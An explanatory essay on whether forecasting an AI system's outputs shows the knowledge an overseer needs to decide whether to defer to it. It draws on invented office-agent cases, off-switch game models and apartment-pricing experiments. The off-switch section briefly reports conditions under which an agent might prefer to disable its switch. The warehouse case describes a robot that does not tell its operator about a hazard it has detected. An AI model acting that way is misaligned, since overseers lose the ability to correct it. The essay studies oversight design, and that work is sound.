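# Whether forecasting an AI's behavior shows the knowledge a deference decision needs

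## Forecasting an AI's output and deciding whether to defer to it

Forward simulation tests how well a person understands an AI system by giving them an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and asking them to forecast the system's output. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems understandable to their users, commonly treat a high score as evidence of understanding. People who work with AI systems also have to decide whether to go along with what a system does, and that depends on whether the system's choice is right and on what will follow from it. Researchers disagree about how far success at forecasting indicates success at making this decision.

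A driver who has used the same navigation app for years knows that it sends her over the hill road whenever the highway slows down. On a freezing January night, she can forecast its route as well as ever, but whether she should follow it depends on whether there is ice on the hill and how good her tires are. Watching the app has taught her nothing about either. A passenger who has never seen the app but drove over the hill an hour ago is better placed to decide. The driver's knowledge still has some use, since she knows which road to ask about before she leaves.

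The driver is an overseer, the person (or model standing in for a person) who must decide whether an AI's choice should stand. Her choice whether to follow the app is a deference decision. Decision-relevant knowledge is whatever would change which option she should take. In her case, that is the state of the road tonight.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines the simulation task that later studies build on. A person gets an input and an explanation of the model, and must state the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the model calls a benign tumor malignant, a person who forecast "malignant" is scored as correct. The simulation score measures how closely the forecasts match the model's outputs, using the share of matches for categories and the average error for numbers.

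Doshi-Velez and Kim classed forward simulation as a simplified task, suited to researchers who want to judge an explanation without a specific end goal in view. They did not offer it as a substitute for experiments on the real task, which they placed closest to practice. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help, and an explanation would succeed if the doctors caught more errors. They left open the question of which simplified tasks can stand in for which real ones.

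They also described a companion test, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the test because asking people to invent edits is hard to do at scale. In their version of counterfactual simulation, people see the model's output and explanation for an input, then predict its output on a changed version of that input. One input was a film review containing the words "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classed as positive. Participants then saw a reworded copy and got credit for predicting whether the model would class that as positive too (it did), not for giving their own opinion of the review.

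Both versions are still in use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had people adjust one attribute of a wine or a mushroom until they thought a classifier's output would flip. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the forecasting version with language models. The model answers a question about a passage, and a predictor must forecast the model's answer to a different question about the same passage.

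### What makes a simulation test sound

Forecasts can match an AI's outputs for reasons unrelated to understanding it, and Hase and Bansal designed their tests to rule out several of these reasons.

The crudest way to forecast an output correctly is to find it in the explanation. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple linear model around a single input and reports how much each feature contributed, along with a predicted probability for the output. Anyone who sees that report while forecasting the same input can read the output from it. Three earlier studies used the same items for explaining and for testing, but Hase and Bansal had participants study explanations of one set of inputs and forecast the outputs for unseen inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants see an explanation of the original input and forecast the output for an edited version.

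A sound test also needs a baseline without explanations. In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then forecast its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and forecast the same new inputs again. Only the gain in accuracy between the two rounds is attributed to the explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also uses this control. Its predictor sees a passage, a question and the model's answer, then forecasts the model's answer to a changed question about the same passage. It makes one forecast with the explanation and one without, and the difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution.

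Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every item, so that a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would gain no advantage. And they balanced the items by whether the model had been right. The reason for this takes a little arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible outputs, the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, and a person who knows the right answer on a share *p* of them simply gives that answer as the forecast. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the forecasts match in a share

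*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

of cases. Hase and Bansal's classifier of incomes was right about 83% of the time. On an ordinary sample of its outputs, someone who knew every true answer (*p* = 1) would score 83% while knowing nothing whatever about the classifier. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, *a* is one half, and the expression comes to one half for any value of *p*. Knowing the answers no longer helps. As for what the tests found in 2020, on small classifiers and with 32 undergraduates, it is now mostly of historical interest: of five explanation methods, only LIME on tables of data and a prototype-based method in counterfactual tests gave clear gains.

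The same balancing means that a high simulation score need not be a sign of good judgment. A participant who forecasts every output on the balanced set correctly, but has no idea of the right answers, scores 100%. Half of the outputs are wrong, and the forecasts don't show which half, so the participant's decisions about which outputs to accept are no better than coin tosses.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used another method to keep outside knowledge out of a preliminary study. Their 24 students forecast the outputs of a classifier that sorted mushrooms into poisonous and edible, or of one that graded wine, but the screen showed only "Type 1" and "Type 2". The students multiplied weights by attribute values or followed a decision tree branch by branch, and some became confident that they remembered the numbers. A student with a perfect score on the mushrooms could not have said which type was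 safe to eat. Even with the names restored, a perfect forecaster who trusted the classifier would have been wrong about roughly one mushroom in five, since the classifier was right on 78.2% of its test set. The design suited the study's purpose, which was to learn how people reason about a model without prior knowledge of mushrooms interfering. But a test that isolates knowledge of the model this well leaves out most of what a person would need to decide whether to eat a mushroom.

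### Three forms of deference decision

How much a forecast could contribute depends on the kind of decision the overseer has to make.

An overseer often sees the AI's output before deciding whether to accept or override it, as when a radiologist reads a scan with a system's verdict next to it. The overseer then has no need to forecast the output. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) states formally that showing people a prediction gives them perfect knowledge of the model's output on that input. The remaining task is error detection, recognizing that this particular output is wrong. Experience of forecasting the system on other inputs might help indirectly. A teacher who has learned that a grading program marks down short essays may look twice at a low grade on a short one. But the teacher must also know, from some source other than the program,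 that a short essay can be good.

An overseer can also give an AI standing permission to act in a class of situations without asking each time. Forecasting matters here because the overseer grants permission before seeing any output. Someone who lets software answer routine letters without review should have some idea of what it will write, but the letters also have to be acceptable. Permission can also be sound without a forecast. Doshi-Velez and Kim list aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that run without human intervention. One reason they give for trusting such systems without an explanation is that people have studied the problem well and validated the solution in real use, even if it is imperfect. This trust rests on a record of results, so it does not require forecasting a particular maneuver.

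In the remaining form, the agent is uncertain and asks an overseer, called its mentor, to decide. The agent has not settled on an output, so the mentor has nothing to forecast and must choose. Choosing well takes task knowledge, which is what the overseer knows about the right answer independently of the AI, and some grasp of where each option leads. Forecasting can matter later if the mentor needs to know how the agent will carry out the answer.

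### What an overseer can know

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that used explanations to improve people's understanding of a model and measured the result. They found that every quantitative measure concerned the right answer (the task decision boundary), the AI's output (the model decision boundary), or where the two differ (model error). Formally, a function *f* assigns the true label to each input *x*, a function *g* assigns the AI's output, and model error is a function *z* with *z*(*x*) = 1 where *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 elsewhere. All three functions exist whether or not anybody knows them. A person holds an approximation to each, and a study of understanding measures how far the approximation is from the original.

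| What the overseer can know | The driver's case | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (*f*) | Which road is better tonight | Quality of the decisions people make, with or without the AI |
| The AI's output (*g*) | Which road the app will pick | Simulation score |
| Where the two differ (*z*) | Whether the app's road is the wrong one tonight | Whether people reject wrong outputs and keep right ones |

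A simulation score compares the person's approximation of *g* with *g*, and involves neither *f* nor *z*. The same is true of counterfactual simulation, which makes the same comparison on a different input.

The AI's output, the right answer, and whether the output is right are connected, which explains why forecasting sometimes looks so valuable. When there are only two possible answers, knowing any two of these determines the third. An overseer who knows the right answer and can forecast the output therefore knows in advance where the AI will fail. Developers debugging a model are often in this position, because they know what the model ought to do and can find its errors by learning what it actually does. Without the right answer, a forecast of the output doesn't show whether the AI will be right. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that explanations cannot fill this gap unless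 people have their own intuitions about the task. When there are more than two possible answers, knowing the output and that it is wrong no longer determines the right answer. If a navigation app picks the wrong road out of four, for example, any of the other three could be right.

Deference decisions also depend on something outside this scheme, namely the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let *q* be the probability, in the overseer's estimation, that the output is right. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a wrong output and *O* the cost of overriding a right one, and suppose the other two outcomes cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*A* and overriding has one of *qO*, so accepting is better when

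*q* > *A* / (*A* + *O*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the overseer should accept the output whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, *q*, the probability that the output is right, must exceed 0.9. Skill at forecasting the AI can matter to this decision only by improving the estimate of *q* or, for a standing permission, by showing which situations the permission will actually cover and therefore how bad each mistake would be.

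### A minimal requirement or a misleading proxy

Researchers who rely on simulation tests have a reasonable case. Hase and Bansal hold that being able to forecast a model's outputs indicates that a person understands why it produces them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that the ability to predict an AI's decisions is a minimal requirement. They argue that if explanations cannot support even that in a controlled setting, where people have no other knowledge to draw on, those explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. They grant that success on such tasks may not carry over to people working with AI systems.

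In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, 200 participants looked at wavy curves with a highlighted region and forecast whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. A peak in the critical region meant A and a valley meant B, but random bumps elsewhere in the curve disguised this rule. Of the 51 people whose highlighting was fully correct, 23 forecast at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named the right one, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues caution that a shape in an abstract curve is hard to put into words, so some of the eleven may have known more than they could express. Even so, the result casts doubt on treating a high score as knowledge of *why* the AI does what it does.

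The design is also limited as evidence about deference because the simulated AI was always right. In the notation above, *f* and *g* were the same function and *z* was zero everywhere, so a participant who correctly forecast the AI's output had also given the right answer, and there was no output that an overseer should have overridden. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish participants' knowledge of the AI from their knowledge of the task. Baer and colleagues recognize this and propose that a later study vary the correctness of the AI separately from the correctness of its explanations.

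On the other side, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, argue that forecasting an AI's output is a misleading proxy for making decisions with its help, because results on the forecasting task did not predict results on the decision task.

These positions can both be true, just as good eyesight is required for driving even though an eye test is a poor way to find out who drives well. But different evidence would count against each. Baer and colleagues make their claim about explanations. Extended to overseers, it would be false if people could defer soundly to a system whose outputs they cannot forecast. The charge that forecasting is a misleading proxy would be much weaker wherever forecasting scores and decision quality rise and fall together. The cases that follow, two constructed and the rest from experiments and practice, test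 both claims.

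## Two constructed cases: a standing permission and a mentor asked for advice

The two cases below are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. They show how a good forecaster can decide badly, but they are not evidence of how often this happens. In the first, an overseer must decide whether to let an agent work unsupervised. In the second, an undecided agent asks a mentor for advice.

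### Three overseers and a standing permission

An office has a software agent that clears out old files. It will handle 100 requests next month. In 90 of them it will move the file to an archive, which saves someone a little work and is worth +1 each. In the other 10 it will delete the only copy of the file, which is worth −20 each. A standing permission to handle all 100 requests without asking is therefore worth 90 − 200 = −110. Refusing permission is worth 0, because the files stay where they are.

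Three overseers will each decide whether to grant the permission. Before deciding, they take a forward simulation test in which they predict the agent's exact action on each of the 100 requests, including which of two archive folders it will use. The folders are equally safe, so nobody in the office cares which one the agent picks.

Overseer A has worked out how the agent picks a folder but has never seen it delete anything. She forecasts an archive folder every time and is right on 90 requests. She expects the permission to be worth +100 and grants it.

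Overseer B has noticed that the agent deletes any file with "draft" in its name, so he forecasts all 10 deletions. He doesn't know how it picks a folder, so he guesses on the other 90 and gets about 45 right, for a score of about 55%. He refuses the standing permission because he knows that some of those drafts exist nowhere else.

Overseer C knows how the agent picks folders and which files it deletes, and she scores 100%. But she believes the office backs up everything overnight and that deletions therefore do no harm. She expects the permission to be worth +90 and grants it.

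The overseer with the lowest score is the only one who avoids losing 110.

A went wrong because a simulation score counts every request equally, while the decision depends on how much each request matters. Of the 290 points at stake across the month (90 from archiving and 200 from deletions), A's correct forecasts cover 90, or 31%, and B's cover about 245, or 84%. Wrongly accepting a deletion loses 20 points and wrongly refusing an archiving loses 1, so the permission is worthwhile only if the agent archives in more than 20 out of every 21 requests, about 95%, and it archives in 90%. Had A known her own score, she could have seen the danger. It meant she would be wrong about one request in ten, and if those errors were as bad as a deletion, far fewer would be enough to make the permission harmful on balance.

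Weather forecasters met the same problem in the 1880s. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that over 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct, counting both "tornado" and "no tornado". Three papers faulting this measure appeared within six months. Tornadoes are rare, so correct forecasts of "no tornado" dominated the total. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research center, puts the improvement over random chance at 36%. In a 1993 essay, Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision, as CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* explains. He also warned that value may not rise steadily with quality unless people take the different aspects of quality into account. The overseers' forecasts are one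 step further from the damage than Finley's, because they predict what an agent will do rather than the damaging event itself.

Deducting points for the wrong folder is unfair to B, and ignoring the folders lifts his score to 100%. But that is also the score of C, who makes the opposite decision. Balancing the test items, as Hase and Bansal did for right and wrong outputs, also helps up to a point. If the test had equal numbers of archivings and deletions and folders counted again, A would score 50%, B about 75% and C 100%. That puts A and B in the right order, but C, who would let the agent destroy ten files, still scores highest.

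No improvement to the forecasting test will catch C's mistake, because she forecasts the agent's behavior correctly and is wrong about the office. A tester could find the mistake by asking her what the office would lose if a particular file disappeared, but she could answer that without knowing anything about the agent.

### Deciding with the action on view

Now suppose the agent has no standing permission, and the overseer approves or rejects each action before the agent takes it. A never expected a deletion, but she knows as well as B does that there are no backups, so she stops all ten deletions when she sees them. She approves the rest, for a total of +90. C approves the same ten deletions.

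| Overseer | Simulation score | Knows there are no backups | Outcome of deciding on a standing permission | Outcome of deciding on each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | −110 | +90 |
| B | 55% | Yes | 0 | +90 |
| C | 100% | No | −110 | −110 |

A and B differ only in how well they can forecast the agent. B's ability to foresee the deletions is worth 110 when they have to decide in advance and nothing when they can see each action.

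B can also do better than refuse. Since he knows which files the agent deletes, he can let it handle everything except files with "draft" in the name and earn +90 without reviewing anything. Reviewing all 100 actions would also earn +90, minus the cost of the reviewer's time, so it stops being worthwhile once each review costs more than 0.9. People make a similar choice when they let a coding agent run some commands freely and require it to ask about others. To choose well, they need to forecast which situations will lead to harmful actions, but they don't need to know anything else about the agent, just as B doesn't need to know about the folders.

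*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an overseer in a similar position. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati make the choices simultaneous because people cannot always monitor each decision, so in practice they decide in advance how closely to watch.

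In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid using a fixed route-finding policy that takes it straight through patches of lava, which the designers added after its training. The simulated human doesn't know where the agent is trying to go, and when it intervenes, it picks at random among the moves that don't lead into lava. Over repeated rounds, the agent learns to ask near the lava and the human learns to oversee there, and the agent then completes its task without touching lava. Like B, this overseer knows little about the agent's plans but knows what must not happen. It has two advantages, though. The designers supplied the rule for which moves are dangerous, and both players have many rounds to learn where oversight is necessary. A person granting a permission over the only copies of some files may not get the chance to learn from a mistake.

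Seeing the action does not help someone who cannot tell what it will lead to. C could have found out about the backups by asking a colleague, but some overseers have no way of checking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse operator supervising a robot that proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. The robot's sensors have detected a failing shelf bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth 430 to her on average, and if it isn't, −840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let it go ahead. She would step in only if she put that chance above 430/1270, or about 34%. Asking her lowers the team's payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls.

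Tong's remedy is for both sides to understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then treat a question as proof of danger and stop the grab. Here, knowing how an agent behaves helps an overseer even though she can see the proposed action. Knowing when the robot asks helps her because its asking depends on something about the shelf that she can't observe. This knowledge would be useless if the robot asked at random. The operator also needs to know how bad a shelf collapse would be for her, which she can't learn by watching the robot.

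### A mentor who answers by forecasting

In the second case, an agent must choose between two actions. The right one is worth +1 and the wrong one −1, and the agent considers each equally likely to be right. Choosing alone has an expected value of 0. Instead, the agent asks a mentor and does whatever the mentor says.

Suppose the mentor knows something about the problem from her own experience and picks the right action 80% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

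Now suppose that the mentor has spent months studying the agent but knows little about the problem. He answers each question by predicting which action the agent would have chosen on its own. Even if his forecasts are perfect, his answers are right only half the time, because the agent's own choices are right only half the time. The expected value is 0, the same as without him. Similarly, a manager doesn't help a new employee choose between two suppliers if he predicts which one she would pick and recommends it.

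The result doesn't depend on his forecasts being perfect. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's own choice is right and *s* the probability that the mentor forecasts that choice correctly. If the mentor's errors are unrelated to the agent's, his answer is right with probability

*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

This is the earlier expression for matching forecasts with the roles swapped, so it is again one half whenever *a* is.

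If the agent has a better idea of what to do, a forecasting mentor can make things worse. Let *a* be 0.7, so that the agent alone would get 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a perfect forecaster's advice, it still gets 0.4. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time gives the right answer with probability 0.66, which lowers the value to 0.32. An independent mentor who is right 80% of the time still raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6, but one who is right 60% of the time lowers it to 0.2. This last mentor does best to tell the agent to use its own judgment, as a club player would with a strong chess program. To do that, she needs to know that the agent's judgment is better than hers, but not what it will choose.

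### What the formal models assume a human knows

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its utility to the human, *U*. It can act at once, which is worth *U*, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. A rational human lets it go ahead only if *U* isn't negative, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. That is at least as much as the robot would get by acting at once or switching itself off, and it's more whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

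For the office agent, acting on an average request is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for someone like B is worth 0.9, because he lets the agent archive and stops it from deleting.

Waiting is valuable because the human knows something about *U*. She knows her own preferences, even though she can't write them down completely for the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she acts on them at least approximately. They remark that a human typically gets some chance to observe the robot and learn what it may do in future, but in the formal game she doesn't have to forecast anything, because the robot announces its action before she decides.

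They also analyze the case where the human's decision has nothing to do with *U*. She then lets the action through with some fixed probability, so the robot learns nothing about *U* from being switched off, and waiting for her is never better than the best it could do alone. The same is true of the forecasting mentor. His answers follow from the agent's habits, which carry no information about which action is right beyond what the agent already has.

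People usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with a human who makes mistakes at random, mostly when little is at stake. When the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

*σ*² × (average slope of the human's approval) − |*μ*| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

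The slope measures how much more likely she is to approve an action as its utility rises. If her approvals don't follow utility at all, the slope is zero and the robot can only lose by waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. The off switch would still be a bad idea for a toddler who makes the trip every morning and may know each turn in advance.

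This picture of human error leaves out people like C. Suppose someone judges actions worth +1 or −1 correctly 80% of the time. Under the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the same person would approve an action worth −20 about once in a trillion times. C approves ten of them in a month, because she has a false belief about backups and makes the same mistake every time. A robot that modeled her as slightly careless would trust her approvals most when the stakes are high, which is when her mistakes do the most harm.

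*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists several conditions under which the off-switch result weakens. The agent may be overconfident about its objective, or the human may be too irrational for her decisions to be informative. If the agent has other ways to learn what the human would have told it, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. These conditions all concern how much the human's answer adds to what the agent knows or believes it knows, not how well she can forecast the agent's behavior.

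Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, make this precise for a rational human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never waits for her decision. If the AI's observations add nothing to hers, there is one in which it always waits. A mentor who knows only what the agent would do clearly has nothing to add.

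Cases where both the human and the AI have relevant information are less tidy. In one of their games, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code on the new system fails without damaging it, for a payoff of −1. If the AI always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. The human gives up control only over the code that can do little harm. To see that this is a good arrangement, she has to know how bad each kind of failure is, just as B had to know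 how bad a deletion is.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask less of the human. Their idealized agent keeps a large collection of models of the world, each weighted by how well it fits the agent's experience. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value among them. Before acting, it draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the estimate beats the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor pick the action.

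The only forecasting in this design is the agent's forecasting of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's only assumption about the mentor is that the agent's collection of mentor models includes the mentor's actual way of choosing. The mentor doesn't have to be rational or know how the agent works. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks for advice less and less often, and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This performance guarantee is weak if the mentor chooses no better than chance.

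*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face errors they cannot undo. It proves that an agent can learn to perform well by asking a mentor for help less and less often and applying the answers to similar situations. The agent may still outperform the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2, and the mentor picks by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time because it sees the rewards and learns from them. The agent in the second constructed case has no such feedback, so the mentor's answer is its only source of information. The mentor's own knowledge matters most in that situation, which is also the usual one when an action can be taken only once.

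Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. For a very broad class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause one. So if people can trust the mentor never to cause a particular catastrophe, the agent probably won't cause it either, even if nobody could have described it in advance. This result depends on the mentor choosing actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watches an agent and steps in when something looks wrong may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have stumbled into it.

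Suppose the agent in the office moves a file into a temporary folder on Monday and empties the folder on Friday. An overseer who reviews each step might approve both, and the file would be lost. If someone had asked her on Monday where the file should go, she would have said the archive. She knows enough to make that choice well for the agent, even though she can't catch its mistakes, and she could have chosen just as well with no idea what it would do on Friday.

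## Apartment prices: better forecasts of the model, no better use of it

To test whether real people who forecast a system well also use it well, an experiment has to measure both in the same people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran two such experiments and two follow-ups, with 3,800 participants in total. Lay people estimated the selling prices of apartments with help from a model that usually judged prices better than they did but was sometimes badly wrong. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses before running them.

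### One model shown in four ways

The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. Its simpler version added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

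A second version used eight features, adding the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances from the subway and a school. Both versions used the same amounts for bathrooms and floor area, and each accounted for 82% of the variation in selling prices. With one exception, described below, the researchers chose test apartments where the two versions gave the same rounded price.

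The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and its dollar amounts were either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, so people with the two-feature model had information that the model did not use.

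Participants with a model first practiced on ten apartments from the Upper West Side of New York. They saw the model's price, guessed the selling price and then learned the actual price. For each of twelve new apartments in the test, they forecast the model's price, saw it, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. They did not learn the real prices during the test.

Let *m* be the model's price, *h* the participant's forecast of it, *e* the participant's own estimate, and *v* the actual selling price. The experiment used three measures:

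- simulation error, |*m* − *h*|, the distance between the forecast and the model's price
- deviation, |*m* − *e*|, the distance between the participant's estimate and the model's price
- prediction error, |*v* − *e*|, the distance between the participant's estimate and the actual price.

Suppose someone forecast that the model would price the 925-square-foot apartment at $1.2 million, saw that it gave $1 million, and settled on $1.1 million as her own estimate. Her simulation error would be $200,000, her deviation $100,000 and her prediction error $175,000. Forward simulation measures only the simulation error.

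Whether a small deviation from the model's price is good depends on the apartment. The first ten test apartments had ordinary layouts. The model missed their selling prices by roughly $170,000 on average, while people with no model missed by $331,000, so most people did well to stay close to the model's prices. The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the model priced them far too high. For those two, a large deviation meant that the participant had noticed something wrong and corrected for it.

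The researchers expected people to forecast the visible two-feature model best, and to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than they followed the hidden eight-feature model. They also expected the groups to differ on the odd apartments, but did not predict in which direction. Understanding the model better might help someone catch its mistakes, or might make them more inclined to go along with it. Their hunch was that seeing the formula would help people catch mistakes.

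### Large differences in forecasting, small ones in pricing

The averages below, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for the first experiment, cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
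| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula forecast the model's prices much better than the other three groups did (*t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001). The statistic *t*, like the *F* used further on, measures the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect. This group's forecasts still missed the model's price by $132,000 on average. Anyone who had worked out the formula on paper would have matched that price to within rounding, so the size of the miss suggests that many participants were estimating by eye.

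Better forecasting of the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The visible two-feature group deviated from the model by $4,000 more than the hidden eight-feature group, a difference well within the noise (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5). The researchers chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a small benefit. But the accuracy of people's prices hardly varied either. Groups with a model differed by up to $129,000 in simulation error but by at most $16,000 in prediction error, about 1% of the average selling price.

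All four groups would have done better by copying the model's price for every ordinary apartment. Their typical mistake was to defer too little, and being good at forecasting the model did not correct it. This makes sense, since they could already see the model's price when they set their own. They needed to know how far it was likely to be from the real price. To judge that, they had only their practice with the ten training apartments, which was the same for every group, and whatever they already knew about housing.

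People in the visible two-feature group reported more confidence in the model than people in the hidden eight-feature group, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (*p* < 0.001). Their prices did not reflect this, and the difference in confidence did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The two odd apartments came last in the test, because people may trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The model misprices both because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom.

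The milder case, the exception mentioned above, was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.1 million. People who had a model priced it worse than people who had none (*t*(1245) = −7.99, *p* < 0.001), probably because the model's price pulled their estimates upward. The evidence on whether seeing the formula made this worse is mixed. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model (*p* = 0.379), yet people who saw a formula ended up further from the true price than people who did not (*F*(1, 994) = 31.98, *p* < 0.001). These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the true price and the model's price gets further from the true price only by getting closer to the model's.

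The other apartment gives a cleaner test. The researchers invented it because there was no apartment in their data on which both versions of the model made the same large mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions priced it at about $1.5 million, with the bathrooms alone adding $1.05 million. There is no real selling price to compare with, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are confident that the model's price was too high, which seems right.

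People who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who did not (*F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003). The group that saw the two-feature model's formula had forecast the model best on the ordinary apartments. Here, its average price was $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's own figure. The other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million.

The eight-feature groups give some reason to doubt that good forecasting causes poor correction. In the researchers' statistical tables, the number of features had a far larger effect on forecasting than seeing the formula did (*F* = 119.54 against 12.57). But on the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula affected correction, while the number of features made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.288). If forecasting skill drove people's corrections, whichever change affected forecasting more should also have affected correction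 more.

In the second experiment, 750 new participants did the same task with prices cut to a tenth, so that the average apartment cost $120,000, to check whether Manhattan prices had confused people. The visible two-feature group again forecast the model best, with a simulation error of $12,000 against $20,000 to $26,000 for the other groups (*t*(594) = −10.41, *p* < 0.001). It again followed the model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature group did (*p* = 0.626). This time the researchers had predicted that people who saw a formula would correct the model less on the odd apartments. They did correct it less on the three-bathroom apartment (*t*(594) = −4.16, *p* < 0.001), where the visible two-feature group's average estimate was $146,000 and the model's was $150,000. On the two-bathroom apartment, the difference was just short of significant (*p* = 0.069).

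### Pricing before meeting the model

The third experiment was meant to measure in another way how closely people follow the model. A person whose final estimate is close to the model's price may have moved a long way toward it, or may have been there from the start. To tell these apart, the researchers used weight of advice, a measure from psychological studies of how people take advice. If *e*₀ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's price and *e* is the estimate afterwards, the weight of advice is

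|*e* − *e*₀| / |*m* − *e*₀|.

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing anything about a model. Then they learned about the model, went through the same apartments again, saw their own first estimate alongside the model's price, and gave a final estimate. They never had to forecast the model's prices.

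The planned comparison again showed no significant difference between the visible two-feature group and the hidden eight-feature group in either weight of advice (*p* = 0.205) or deviation (*p* = 0.384). But the full tables in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper show that people in the two visible groups, who saw a formula, together gave the model's price somewhat more weight than people who did not see one (*F* = 10.47, *p* = 0.001). In the first experiment, by contrast, the visible groups deviated slightly more from the model. So seeing the formula may affect how closely people follow a model on ordinary cases, but not in any consistent direction.

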